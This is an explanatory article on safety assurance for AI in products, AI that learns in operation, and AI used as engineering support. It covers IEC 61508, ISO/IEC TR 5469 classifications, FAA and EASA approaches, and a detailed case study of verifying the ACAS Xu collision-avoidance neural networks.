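# Safety assurance for AI in the product, AI that learns in operation, and AI used as engineering support

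## The three positions of AI and the basics of safety assurance

Safety assurance is the work and evidence that justify the claim that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers do this work before a product such as an aircraft or a pacemaker goes into service, and continue it while the product is in use. For most of its history, the discipline dealt with machines and programs that people had designed piece by piece. Artificial intelligence (AI), especially machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples, has now entered this work in three places. Manufacturers build AI into products, some products continue to learn in operation, and engineers use AI to write, analyse and test other systems, which may contain no AI.

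What a manufacturer has to show, and when, depends on how it uses AI. An assessor can examine a network once, before release, if the network never changes afterward. That examination loses its value if the network keeps learning in operation. Where AI only helped to design the product, the design may be the right thing to examine.

### Hazard, risk and safety function

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes it as a basic standard for every kind of industry, covering both hardware and software. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, repeats the main definitions from IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national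 edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469.

In safety assurance, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy motorised garage door coming down. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a door that closes on a timer poses more risk than the same door when it moves only while someone who can see it holds down a button. Safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Some risk always remains, and how much people accept depends on the context and the state of the art.

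IEC 61508 ranks three ways of reducing risk. The designer of a garage door first tries to make it inherently safe, for example with a light panel and a weak motor. Guards and protective devices come next, and information for the user, such as a warning label, comes last. Safety functions belong among the protective devices. On the garage door, a beam of light crosses the opening near the floor, and when something interrupts it, the controller stops the motor and sends the door back up. *AI at work* (2021), a study of technical standards for AI in workplaces, gives such light barriers as an example of a classic safety function. By definition, a safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event, so the beam protects against crushing but not against a snapped spring.

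*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), warns that an AI component outside the safety system can still raise the risk by making the safety system act more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that something is in the way of the closing door ten times a year, and the barrier fails to react to one such demand in a thousand. The door then comes down on something about once in a hundred years. If a new AI controller closes the door far more often and demands rise to fifty a year, the interval shrinks to twenty years, although the barrier has not changed.

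The rigour the barrier needs depends on how bad its failure would be. Standards express this as an integrity level. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, the car standard ISO 26262 has automotive levels (ASIL) A to D, and aviation has design assurance levels (DAL) A to E. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes how engineers identify a hazardous event, assess its ASIL and assign that level to a safety goal. Every requirement they derive from the goal inherits the level, which determines which development methods the standard recommends, and how strongly.

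The barrier can fail in two ways. The lamp that emits the beam may burn out, which is a random hardware failure. Engineers cannot predict when this will happen in a particular door, but they can estimate the rate across thousands of doors, and a second lamp helps. Alternatively, the designer may have mounted the beam so high that a crawling child passes underneath. This is a systematic failure, which follows deterministically from a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing, the operating procedures or similar factors. A second beam at the same height would not help, because the child would pass under it too. Functional safety first dealt with random failures and turned to systematic ones as software took over safety functions, since software does not wear out.

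A fixed network's mistakes are systematic. The same weights (the numbers set by training) and the same picture give the same wrong answer in every copy sold. Developers usually learn of these mistakes through an error rate on test data, which can mislead because it looks like a lamp's failure rate but holds only for the mix of cases in the test. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, gives the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed where the patients are very different. Cases that were rare become common, and errors rise even though the model has not changed.

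A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning to support each safety claim. The door's top claim might be that it will not crush anyone in ordinary domestic use. Narrower claims would support it: the beam detects a crawling child, the motor reverses in time, and the door stops if the lamp fails. Each would have its own drawing, measurement or test record.

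### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Engineers usually picture development as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the whole system to its smallest parts, and tests run up the right side, each checking the requirement opposite it. For the garage door, the chain might start at "do not crush anyone", pass through "reverse when anything interrupts the beam" and "read the sensor every ten milliseconds", and end at a few lines of code with a test for each. A reviewer can follow the chain in both directions to confirm that every line of code traces back to a requirement and every requirement has a test.

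Suppose the manufacturer replaces the beam with a camera and a neural network trained on pictures to report whether a person is in the doorway. The top requirement still applies, and so does the next one down, perhaps "detect a person within half a second", but the manufacturer cannot write the requirements below that. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described this problem in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. In ordinary engineering, the designer derives the lower requirements and justifies them by explaining how they meet the higher ones. With a learned component, the designer cannot derive requirements that describe the implementation, and so cannot show that they cover the level above. The lowest-level requirements are the trained algorithm itself, which may be thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and nobody can identify which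 weights deal with children in dark coats.

Data take the place of the missing requirements. According to the National Academies, the data specify what a machine-learned component should do, but this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Networks can also fit the data for the wrong reason. One system that told bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, a cue reinforced by training pictures of bears in snow.

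Mathematical proof is of limited help in verifying neural networks. To prove that a network always reports a car when there is one, somebody must define in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a car, and nobody knows how. Proofs exist for narrower properties, such as resistance to small disturbances of the image, but the methods do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore relies on testing, which provides weaker evidence for a network than for conventional code. A reader of conventional code can see when a whole range of inputs takes the same branch, and so how far one test result extends, but cannot learn this from a network's weights. The FAA adds that failure mode and effects analysis, the standard exercise of listing how each part could fail and with what result, is difficult because engineers may be unable to identify the network's anomalous behaviour.

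The problem is confined to the trained model, though. The FAA separates the model, which is a mathematical function, from its implementation in chips and code, which it calls entirely traditional. TR 5469 makes a similar distinction. Engineers can review the software libraries beneath a neural network by ordinary means, but the deep-learning model on top is hard to review that way. The car industry has split its standards along similar lines. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the other elements of the vehicle, including AI components that are not models.

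Learning does not always break the chain. If a model has few enough parameters for engineers to extract, analyse and verify after training, such as the two coefficients of a straight line fitted to data, TR 5469 lets it count as ordinary engineering. The FAA attributes the break to the implementation being learned rather than designed, whereas TR 5469 attributes it to complexity beyond human analysis. The second explanation seems more accurate because it also accounts for the learned components that cause no trouble.

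### Two questions behind the three positions

AI can hold three positions. It can be part of the delivered product as a model that is trained before release and does not change in use. It can be part of the product and continue to learn in operation. Or it can serve as engineering support, helping people to specify, design, code, analyse or test another system without being part of it. The positions differ in whether the AI is inside the product or only helps to make it and, separately, in whether it changes after approval.

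An AI product learns in operation when its model's behaviour changes without anyone approving the new version. Nobody can then qualify each version, so the assurance has to address the learning process itself. A manufacturer that collects video from the doors it has sold, retrains its network at headquarters and ships a new version every month has not made a product that learns in operation. The FAA treats each such version as a new fixed implementation that must go through assurance before release, and the effort this takes limits how often new versions can appear.

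Change matters much less when AI is used as engineering support. A supplier may replace a language model overnight, and the same request may produce different code the next morning. This makes results harder to reproduce, but it does not alter garage doors that are already installed. It matters more whether somebody checks the tool's output. If nobody does, the engineers need to show that the tool itself is reliable, a process called tool qualification.

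One system can use AI in several positions. The door's camera might run a fixed network trained on pictures that a second model labelled. The FAA lists this kind of labelling among the uses of AI in design. The maintenance company might also compare the motor's behaviour with a digital twin, a model that keeps learning from the motor's readings. If the labelling model is bad at recognising people in wheelchairs, that weakness can reach the product through the training data, even though the labelling model itself stays on the developer's computers. A safety case that examined only the delivered software would therefore be incomplete.

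### The classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 is the most detailed general attempt to sort such uses. Its scope covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to help design and develop safety functions. Learning in operation is not a separate category and appears only as a condition on the others. The report covers only protective devices. It offers no method for AI in inherently safe design or in information for users, such as an AI-written warning label.

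One of the scheme's two axes is the usage level, which runs from A1 to D and describes how close the AI comes to the safety function. Levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside a safety-relevant system. A1 applies if the AI can make the system's decisions automatically, and A2 if it cannot, as with a diagnostic feature. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development. B1 applies if "automated decision-making of the function developed using AI technology is possible", and B2 if it is not. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, such as by raising or lowering the number of demands, as the door controller did. Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because the designer has segregated it well enough.

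The other axis is the technology class. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the AI. In Class II, they are not quite enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that cover what is missing. In Class III, they are not enough and no such additions are available. The class therefore depends partly on current knowledge, and a type of network could move from Class III to Class II when someone finds an adequate way to verify it. The table below combines the axes and adds the footnotes on learning as a last column.

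| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | When the AI may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: in the safety-relevant system, can decide automatically | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known in 2024 | During development only |
| A2: in the safety-relevant system, cannot decide automatically | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known in 2024 | During development only |
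| B1: development only, resulting function can decide automatically | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known in 2024 | During development only |
| B2: development only, no automatic decisions by the function | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known in 2024 | During development only |
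| C: outside the safety function, indirect effect | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known in 2024 | During development only |
| D: outside the safety function, no effect | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Also in operation |

The additional requirements in the Class II cells differ by level, even though the cells look alike. The report gives only examples of these requirements. In the bottom row the class makes no difference, because safety there depends on segregation rather than on knowledge of the model.

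Two footnotes to the last column contain the scheme's most important rule, that AI may learn in operation only at level D. Even level C, which includes AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable, allows learning only during development. TR 5469 explains in its introduction that as a model keeps improving itself, its behaviour moves away from what engineers rigorously tested, which weakens the test evidence. A later clause on automation is milder. It notes that learning systems can deviate from their specification and are hard to validate, and calls for very careful consideration before anyone uses them at levels A to C, but it does not rule them out. A manufacturer who wanted to argue for a learning component at level C could cite that clause, but would still have to address the restriction in the table.

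Neither axis includes integrity levels. A network that can decide automatically is placed in row A1 whether its safety function protects people from a garage door or a chemical reactor. The difference in severity has to be handled by the existing standards that the cells refer to, which set stricter requirements for more severe hazards. For a Class II component, an engineer can therefore see from the scheme that additional evidence is necessary, but not how much more of it the reactor needs than the door.

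None of this is binding, and the report calls the scheme an example, including in the title of its table. Nemko, a certification company, explains that technical reports offer guidance, while standards set requirements. Engineers have still adopted the scheme. The IET recommends it as a guide to how different AI technologies affect safety risk. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) presents a system to help operators follow a gas leak. It treats assigning a usage level as the first task in designing any AI-enabled safety-related system.

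### One function, classified three ways

The door's camera shows how much safety assurance depends on the AI's position. In all three positions, a deep neural network performs the same function of recognising people in pictures of the doorway.

In one design, the manufacturer removes the light beam, so the network's output alone stops the door. This is level A1. Under TR 5469, deep-learning models are expected to fall into Class II or III, so the manufacturer must identify additional methods that together reduce the risk enough. These could include tests across lighting conditions, checks on the training data, and perhaps a runtime monitor, which is a simpler component that overrides the network when its output crosses a limit. If the manufacturer cannot identify such methods, the table provides no way to justify the design. The network must also stop learning before release.

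In another design, the door keeps its beam and the network is used only in the laboratory. Engineers run it over months of recorded video to find moments when the beam missed a person standing in the doorway, and then move the beam. This is engineering support, and B2 looks like the right level because the network only finds material for people to study. If the engineers had used AI to generate the rule for stopping the door, the level would be B1. The main danger at B2 is that the network misses something the engineers need to see. If it overlooks the same crawling children as the beam does, the engineers will conclude that the beam is well placed.

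In the last design, the beam again protects the doorway, and the network switches on a lamp when someone approaches. The network runs on its own computer, with no connection to the motor or the beam. This puts it at level D, where the technology class no longer matters and the network may keep learning the household's habits. Level D requires this isolation as well as a harmless task. If the manufacturer ran the lamp feature on the door's safety controller to save a few euros, a surge in the feature's computing load could delay the command to reverse the door. The feature would then no longer qualify for level D, and the network would not be allowed to keep learning, unless the manufacturer could show that the shared controller isolates the lamp feature from the safety function.

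### The FAA's distinctions and priorities

The FAA's roadmap partly overlaps with TR 5469 but makes a main division out of a distinction that TR 5469 leaves to footnotes. One of the roadmap's guiding principles separates learned AI, which is static in operation, from learning AI, which adapts during operation. The FAA avoided the terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might think they refer to an internet connection. In the FAA's account, the safety question is whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control.

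The roadmap also distinguishes the safety of AI from AI for safety. This resembles the distinction between AI in the product and AI used to make it, but it is based on the AI's purpose rather than where the AI is used. AI for safety includes language models that help to develop and test software, which is engineering support. It also includes the analysis of flight data for early signs of an accident, and possibly better pilot training, neither of which makes or checks a product in the usual sense. Whatever the use, companies stay responsible for their products and for showing compliance, "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

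The FAA organises its whole plan around severity, which is absent from TR 5469's table. It wants to gain experience first with low-risk applications, such as experimental aircraft and small drones, and with functions whose failure would have minor effects. For a small drone, it considers that DAL D, the second lowest assurance level, may be enough even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. It would then increase the rigour as it gains experience, until the methods are fit for airliners.

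Its time estimates follow the same order. In July 2024 the FAA thought that internationally harmonised methods for high-criticality learned AI might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. It aimed to demonstrate the feasibility of using AI to improve safety in three to six years. Within that work it put the analysis of operational data first, as the most mature use. Using language models to develop software, test it and trace requirements came second, with a warning that they can produce spurious material. These models may help to maintain traceability in conventional software, even though the same technology breaks it when used inside the product. The FAA gave AI that learns in operation a lower priority and no target date. It expected such AI to remain in the discovery stage for more than three years, and suggested that it might need new regulations, with active monitoring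 or recurrent certification.

Both documents keep systems that learn in operation away from serious safety functions for now. TR 5469 excludes them through a condition in a table but does not explain what evidence would lift it. The FAA leaves them to research, but says that assurance would have to be built into either the operating environment or the learning process.

### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

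ISO and IEC are developing a more demanding document, the technical specification TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), to turn TR 5469 into preliminary requirements. They approved the work in September 2023 and, according to the IET, planned to publish the specification in 2026. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024, and comments on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* still listed TS 22440 as a committee draft under development, with little time left to publish it that year as planned.

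The new specification has almost the same scope as TR 5469. *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry for the requirements part from DIN, the German standards institute, lists the same three uses but adds that AI used to design and develop safety functions may also help to verify them. DIN's entry for the guidance part has the same list. Both parts are for use alongside existing functional safety standards, so the new specification will not replace IEC 61508 or related standards. BSI, the British standards body, reports no change of scope from the original deliverable and describes a joint working group of the international committees for AI and for functional safety.

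These public descriptions do not mention usage levels or technology classes. They leave open whether the specification will keep, change or drop the table from A1 to D, and whether the restriction on learning in operation will become a requirement rather than a footnote.

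## A fixed neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that track nearby aircraft and advise how to avoid them. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can advise turning left or right. It normally looks up this advice in a very large table. Researchers at Stanford University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a prototype that replaces the table with small neural networks. These networks are fixed, meaning they do not change after training. They would be level A1 in TR 5469's scheme because their output determines whether the drone turns.

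The prototype is a research design, not an approved product, but other researchers have analysed its networks so often that the networks have become a standard test for neural network verification methods.

### Why the table became 45 networks

ACAS Xu consults its table once a second. Seven numbers describe the encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction from the drone's nose, its heading relative to the drone's, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" leaves the drone free to continue, a weak left or right means a turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right means a turn at 3 degrees per second.

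For every point on a grid of these seven numbers, the table holds a score for each of the five advisories, and the system picks the advisory with the best score. Designers calculated the scores in advance with dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each situation from the value of the situations that can follow it. The system needs all five scores because it averages them over several possible intruder positions to allow for sensor error, and combines them across intruders when there are several.

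In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report that the grid has 120 million points. The table holds 600 million scores and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers reduced its size by a factor of 180. Modern computers can easily store this much, but older certified aircraft computers cannot, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The researchers estimated that anything below 120 megabytes would fit on the older equipment.

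The researchers first tried decision trees, which sort cases through a series of threshold questions. Even at 100 megabytes, the trees gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of states. A 2.4-megabyte neural network differed in only 2%, but getting this result required a change to how errors were penalised in training. The best and second-best scores are often nearly equal, so a network can estimate every score well and still rank the wrong turn first. The researchers therefore penalised an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. This raised the share of states in which the network kept the table's turning advice from 72–74% with the usual penalty to 90–94%.

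The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. The researchers solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Only one network runs at a time, and it takes the other five numbers as input and outputs five scores.

Julian and colleagues then simulated ten million encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.472 in 10,000 with the table and 1.451 in 10,000 with the final networks. If every encounter counted equally, there would be 1,472 near collisions with the table and 1,451 with the networks, and chance could easily explain that difference. The simulation supports the claim that the networks are about as safe as the table, but gives little support to the claim that they are safer. An earlier set of the 45 networks did clearly worse, at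 1.846 in 10,000. The final networks also reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

This is an unusually favourable case for a learned component because, unlike the training pictures for the garage door's camera, the table gives the right answer at every grid point. Engineers can check the network at all of these points, but they still need to know what it does between them and whether following the table is safe.

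### A proof on two neurons

Formal verification can cover every input within a range, including those between grid points, while simulation covers only the encounters that engineers run. The engineer states a property, which is a range of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that no input in the range breaks the condition.

An invented network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Its input, x, is the intruder's sideways position in miles, from −1 (a mile to the left) to 1 (a mile to the right). Both neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. One neuron receives x and the other receives −x, and the network adds their results:

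y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

For an intruder 0.4 miles to the left, x is −0.4. The neurons output 0 and 0.4, so y is 0.4, the sideways distance without the direction. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain it and passes the intervals through the network.

| Range of x | Neuron receiving x | Neuron receiving −x | Calculated range of y |
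|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The calculation in the top row fails to prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5. The interval is correct but too wide, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which could happen only if the intruder were a mile to the left and a mile to the right at the same time. The verifier splits the problem at zero, where one neuron switches off and the other switches on. In each half, y is at most 1, and the halves cover the whole range, so the property holds for every possible x.

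If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.8, splitting could not have proved it. The verifier would eventually reach an input such as x = 0.9, where y is also 0.9. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network once. The only other possible outcome is that the verifier runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

Verification runs out of time because it splits each ReLU into an on case and an off case. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The verifier it introduced, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, and searches for an input that breaks the property. During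 the search, a neuron's output may temporarily differ from the value the ReLU would give for its input. Reluplex repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits a neuron into cases only after it has needed repair five times. It also keeps tightening the intervals of possible neuron values. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

### What Reluplex proved, refuted and left open

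Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on a single one.

| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant and much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
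| 3 and 4: for an intruder straight ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 each | 42 each | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: advice is consistent in a particular region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| 7: with large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8: with large vertical separation after a "weak left", the network advises only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

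In total, the 171 checks produced 130 proofs and 36 refutations, with 5 left undecided. The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours of computing time. General-purpose solvers would have completed far fewer of these checks. On eight much simpler problems, with a limit of four hours each, the best of these solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the table, which simulations had also suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. But they accepted the 35 refutations of property 2. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. That may well be harmless, but the researchers decided that it was after seeing the result. An assessor would want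 engineers to justify the properties beforehand, because otherwise they could explain away any inconvenient counterexample.

The proofs could also be wrong because Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers measured the rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

### Collisions in a closed loop

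Every property in the table concerns a single run of one network. An encounter lasts a minute or more, during which the advice changes the drone's course, the new course changes the next input, and the system switches between networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this whole loop. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice at once and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so if it is unsafe under them, it is unlikely to be safe under realistic conditions.

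Their method works backward from collisions. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all such cases into about 1.27 million small groups according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were flying level with each other or closing vertically. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks there to see whether they would have given the advisory that led to the collision. If not, they discarded that history. Otherwise, they went back another second.

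If every history of a group reaches a point with no possible earlier state, no encounter can end in that collision. If a history leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, it is a complete path to a collision. The researchers rounded the inputs to a grid to keep the number of network runs finite, then replayed the collisions on the original networks without rounding.

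This produced real collisions, usually within a minute of computing. In one, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get away. In another, the intruder was chasing the drone, which was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds and went wrong in the last few. As the intruder passed directly behind the drone, its direction from the drone jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and the advice switched from weak left to strong right.

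Bak and Tran could prove safety only under restrictions. With the drone's speed limited to 1,000–1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises), they found no path to a collision in 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision. They also proved safety for one pair of low speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. The proofs apply to the version with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer could rely on them only by building the rounding into the product. Bak and Tran suggest that doing so might make certification easier.

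Random simulation would have missed much of this. An average of 17 collisions occurred in each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same height. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in every 14 batches. Most of the collisions in level flight involved a very fast intruder and a slow drone, a combination that may be rare in practice. This is a fair reason to think the overall risk is small. The simulations by Julian and colleagues had estimated this kind of average risk, but an average can look good when the system prevents many collisions and causes a few, as it did in the chase from behind.

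Proofs about the networks' outputs could not have ruled out these collisions. Property 3 requires the network to advise something other than "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, but it does not require the turn to go the right way or begin early enough. When the slow drone failed to escape, the likely remedy was to activate the system at a greater distance, which is a decision about the system, not about any single network output. The jump in the intruder's direction came from how the designers had encoded an angle. A safety case could use the proved properties as evidence about the networks, but it would still need a separate argument about how the aircraft move.

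Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the original table, so their results do not show whether compression caused the collisions or the table would also have led to some of them.

### What verifiers can do in 2025 and 2026

Since the 2017 results, verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become a worked example in commercial software, in MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*. Engineers can also choose among several kinds of verifier. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that carries intervals through a network, as in the two-neuron example, but can also use zonotopes, which are shapes that record how quantities depend on each other. With a zonotope, the verifier can show that the two neurons do not reach 1 together, so it may need fewer splits.

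*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which often process images. Network size is still an obstacle, as the National Academies noted, and so is the difficulty of specifying what an image contains. ACAS Xu avoids the second problem because each of its networks has five meaningful inputs, so an engineer can write "the intruder is near and on the left" as a few ranges of numbers.

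### Keeping the table as a fallback

A designer can find out where the networks might give the wrong advice and use the table there, instead of proving that their advice is always right. Damour and colleagues proposed such a hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table, and used verifiers to work out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside each box. A box passes if the table gives each of those advisories at one or more of the box's corners. For each box that fails, the designers store the corresponding piece of the table on board.

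In flight, a simple check determines which box the current encounter falls into. The system uses the network if that box passed and the stored piece of table if it did not. The check therefore serves as a runtime monitor, although it uses only the network's input, not its output.

How much of the table must be stored as a fallback depends on how closely the network matches it. Damour and colleagues needed 974 kilobytes of fallback for the networks that Katz and colleagues had analysed. They then trained their own networks on the whole table and tested them on the same data. Testing on the training data normally hides how well a model performs on new cases, but here the table contains every grid point that matters. These networks needed only about 4 kilobytes of fallback. A fast verifier handled most boxes in about a quarter of an hour, and slower, exact verifiers took two to three days for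 the rest.

These figures apply to aircraft at the same height and at one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the drone and 414 for the intruder. That covers 304,000 of about 36.8 million boxes, or one in 121. The researchers argued that these speeds are usually the worst case, since advice is similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. The full memory requirement may be much higher. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 65 megabytes for networks and fallback together when only one of the table's parameters is fixed.

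Boniol and colleagues also found that the original networks copied the tables poorly in the states that matter most, those where the correct advisory is a turn. Five of the networks matched the tables in only 57–70% of these states, compared with 92–99% of states where the advisory is "clear of conflict". Julian and colleagues had reported 90–94% for their single large network. Part of the gap may come from the tables, since Boniol and colleagues used larger ones than the 2018 work did. Still, most states require no turn, so a network can have high average accuracy while often choosing the wrong advisory near a collision.

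Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from 2017 on the tables used as the fallback, and four of the properties fail on some tables. Property 5, which asks for "strong right" when a near intruder approaches from the left, fails on two of the five tables. Katz and colleagues had proved it for only one network, so the results need not contradict each other. But if the properties express what pilots and engineers want, the tables that violate them are wrong in places, and the hybrid will repeat those errors. Otherwise, some of the properties that researchers proved were never real requirements.

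The same work casts doubt on the need for neural networks. Boniol and colleagues rewrote the tables as binary decision diagrams, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions that share their common branches. The diagrams give exactly the same advice as the tables at every grid point. They take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table, or about 12 megabytes in total, a tenth of the limit that Julian and colleagues had set. Engineers can check a property on the complete logic and get an exact answer. For a single intruder, the diagrams seem the better choice because there is no learned component to verify. However, they leave out the scores, so they can't handle several intruders at once, and a manufacturer whose drone must do so would still have a reason to consider networks.

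### What European aviation asks of a fixed model

Standards for aircraft systems, software and electronic hardware already cover the hybrid's conventional parts, including the check and the stored pieces of table, but not the training of a network. *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), finds the existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning. A special condition adds requirements for a particular product where the general rules have a gap. The document also summarises the framework of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which has four building blocks: an analysis of the AI's trustworthiness, learning assurance, explainability and the mitigation of safety risks.

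Learning assurance comes closest to the traditional chain from requirement to test. EASA describes it as a W-shaped process, which extends the V of ordinary development to cover the work on data and training. Engineers state what the model must do and in which conditions, collect and check the data, train the model, and verify the result. They then convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft and verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour.

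The ACAS Xu networks show what these steps might involve. Pagetti's (2023) slides on certifying AI define the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, as a set of permitted input ranges. Engineers can also use those ranges to work out which data they need, and the table supplies an answer for every grid point within them. They would have to justify training choices such as the unequal penalty for errors. To verify the networks, they could combine the comparison with the table, formal proofs and simulation. The fallback would count toward safety risk mitigation. Engineers would also have to verify the behaviour of the complete system, because Bak and Tran found collisions inside the input ranges that the designers had used for training.

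EASA began to turn this framework into rules with its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated November 2025 according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA presents it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that the requirements do not depend on a particular technology. The NPA sets out a general framework, which EASA planned to apply to specific fields of aviation through a second proposal in 2026.

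The proposal covers AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). Aerospace Innovations reports that the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. The ACAS Xu networks' training method falls within this scope because they learned from the table's scores, which is supervised learning.

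The evidence a manufacturer needs should depend on how serious a failure would be, as in the FAA's roadmap. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, the guidance that preceded the NPA, has a chapter on this proportionality. Collision avoidance would be a demanding case on any such scale. The W-shaped process also suits only fixed models, because neither of its two verifications would apply to a model that kept learning in service.

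EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze it before release, so adding this method does not by itself permit learning in operation. The new issue also explores Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. A drone that made avoidance turns unsupervised would probably fall under Level 3, which the NPA does not cover.

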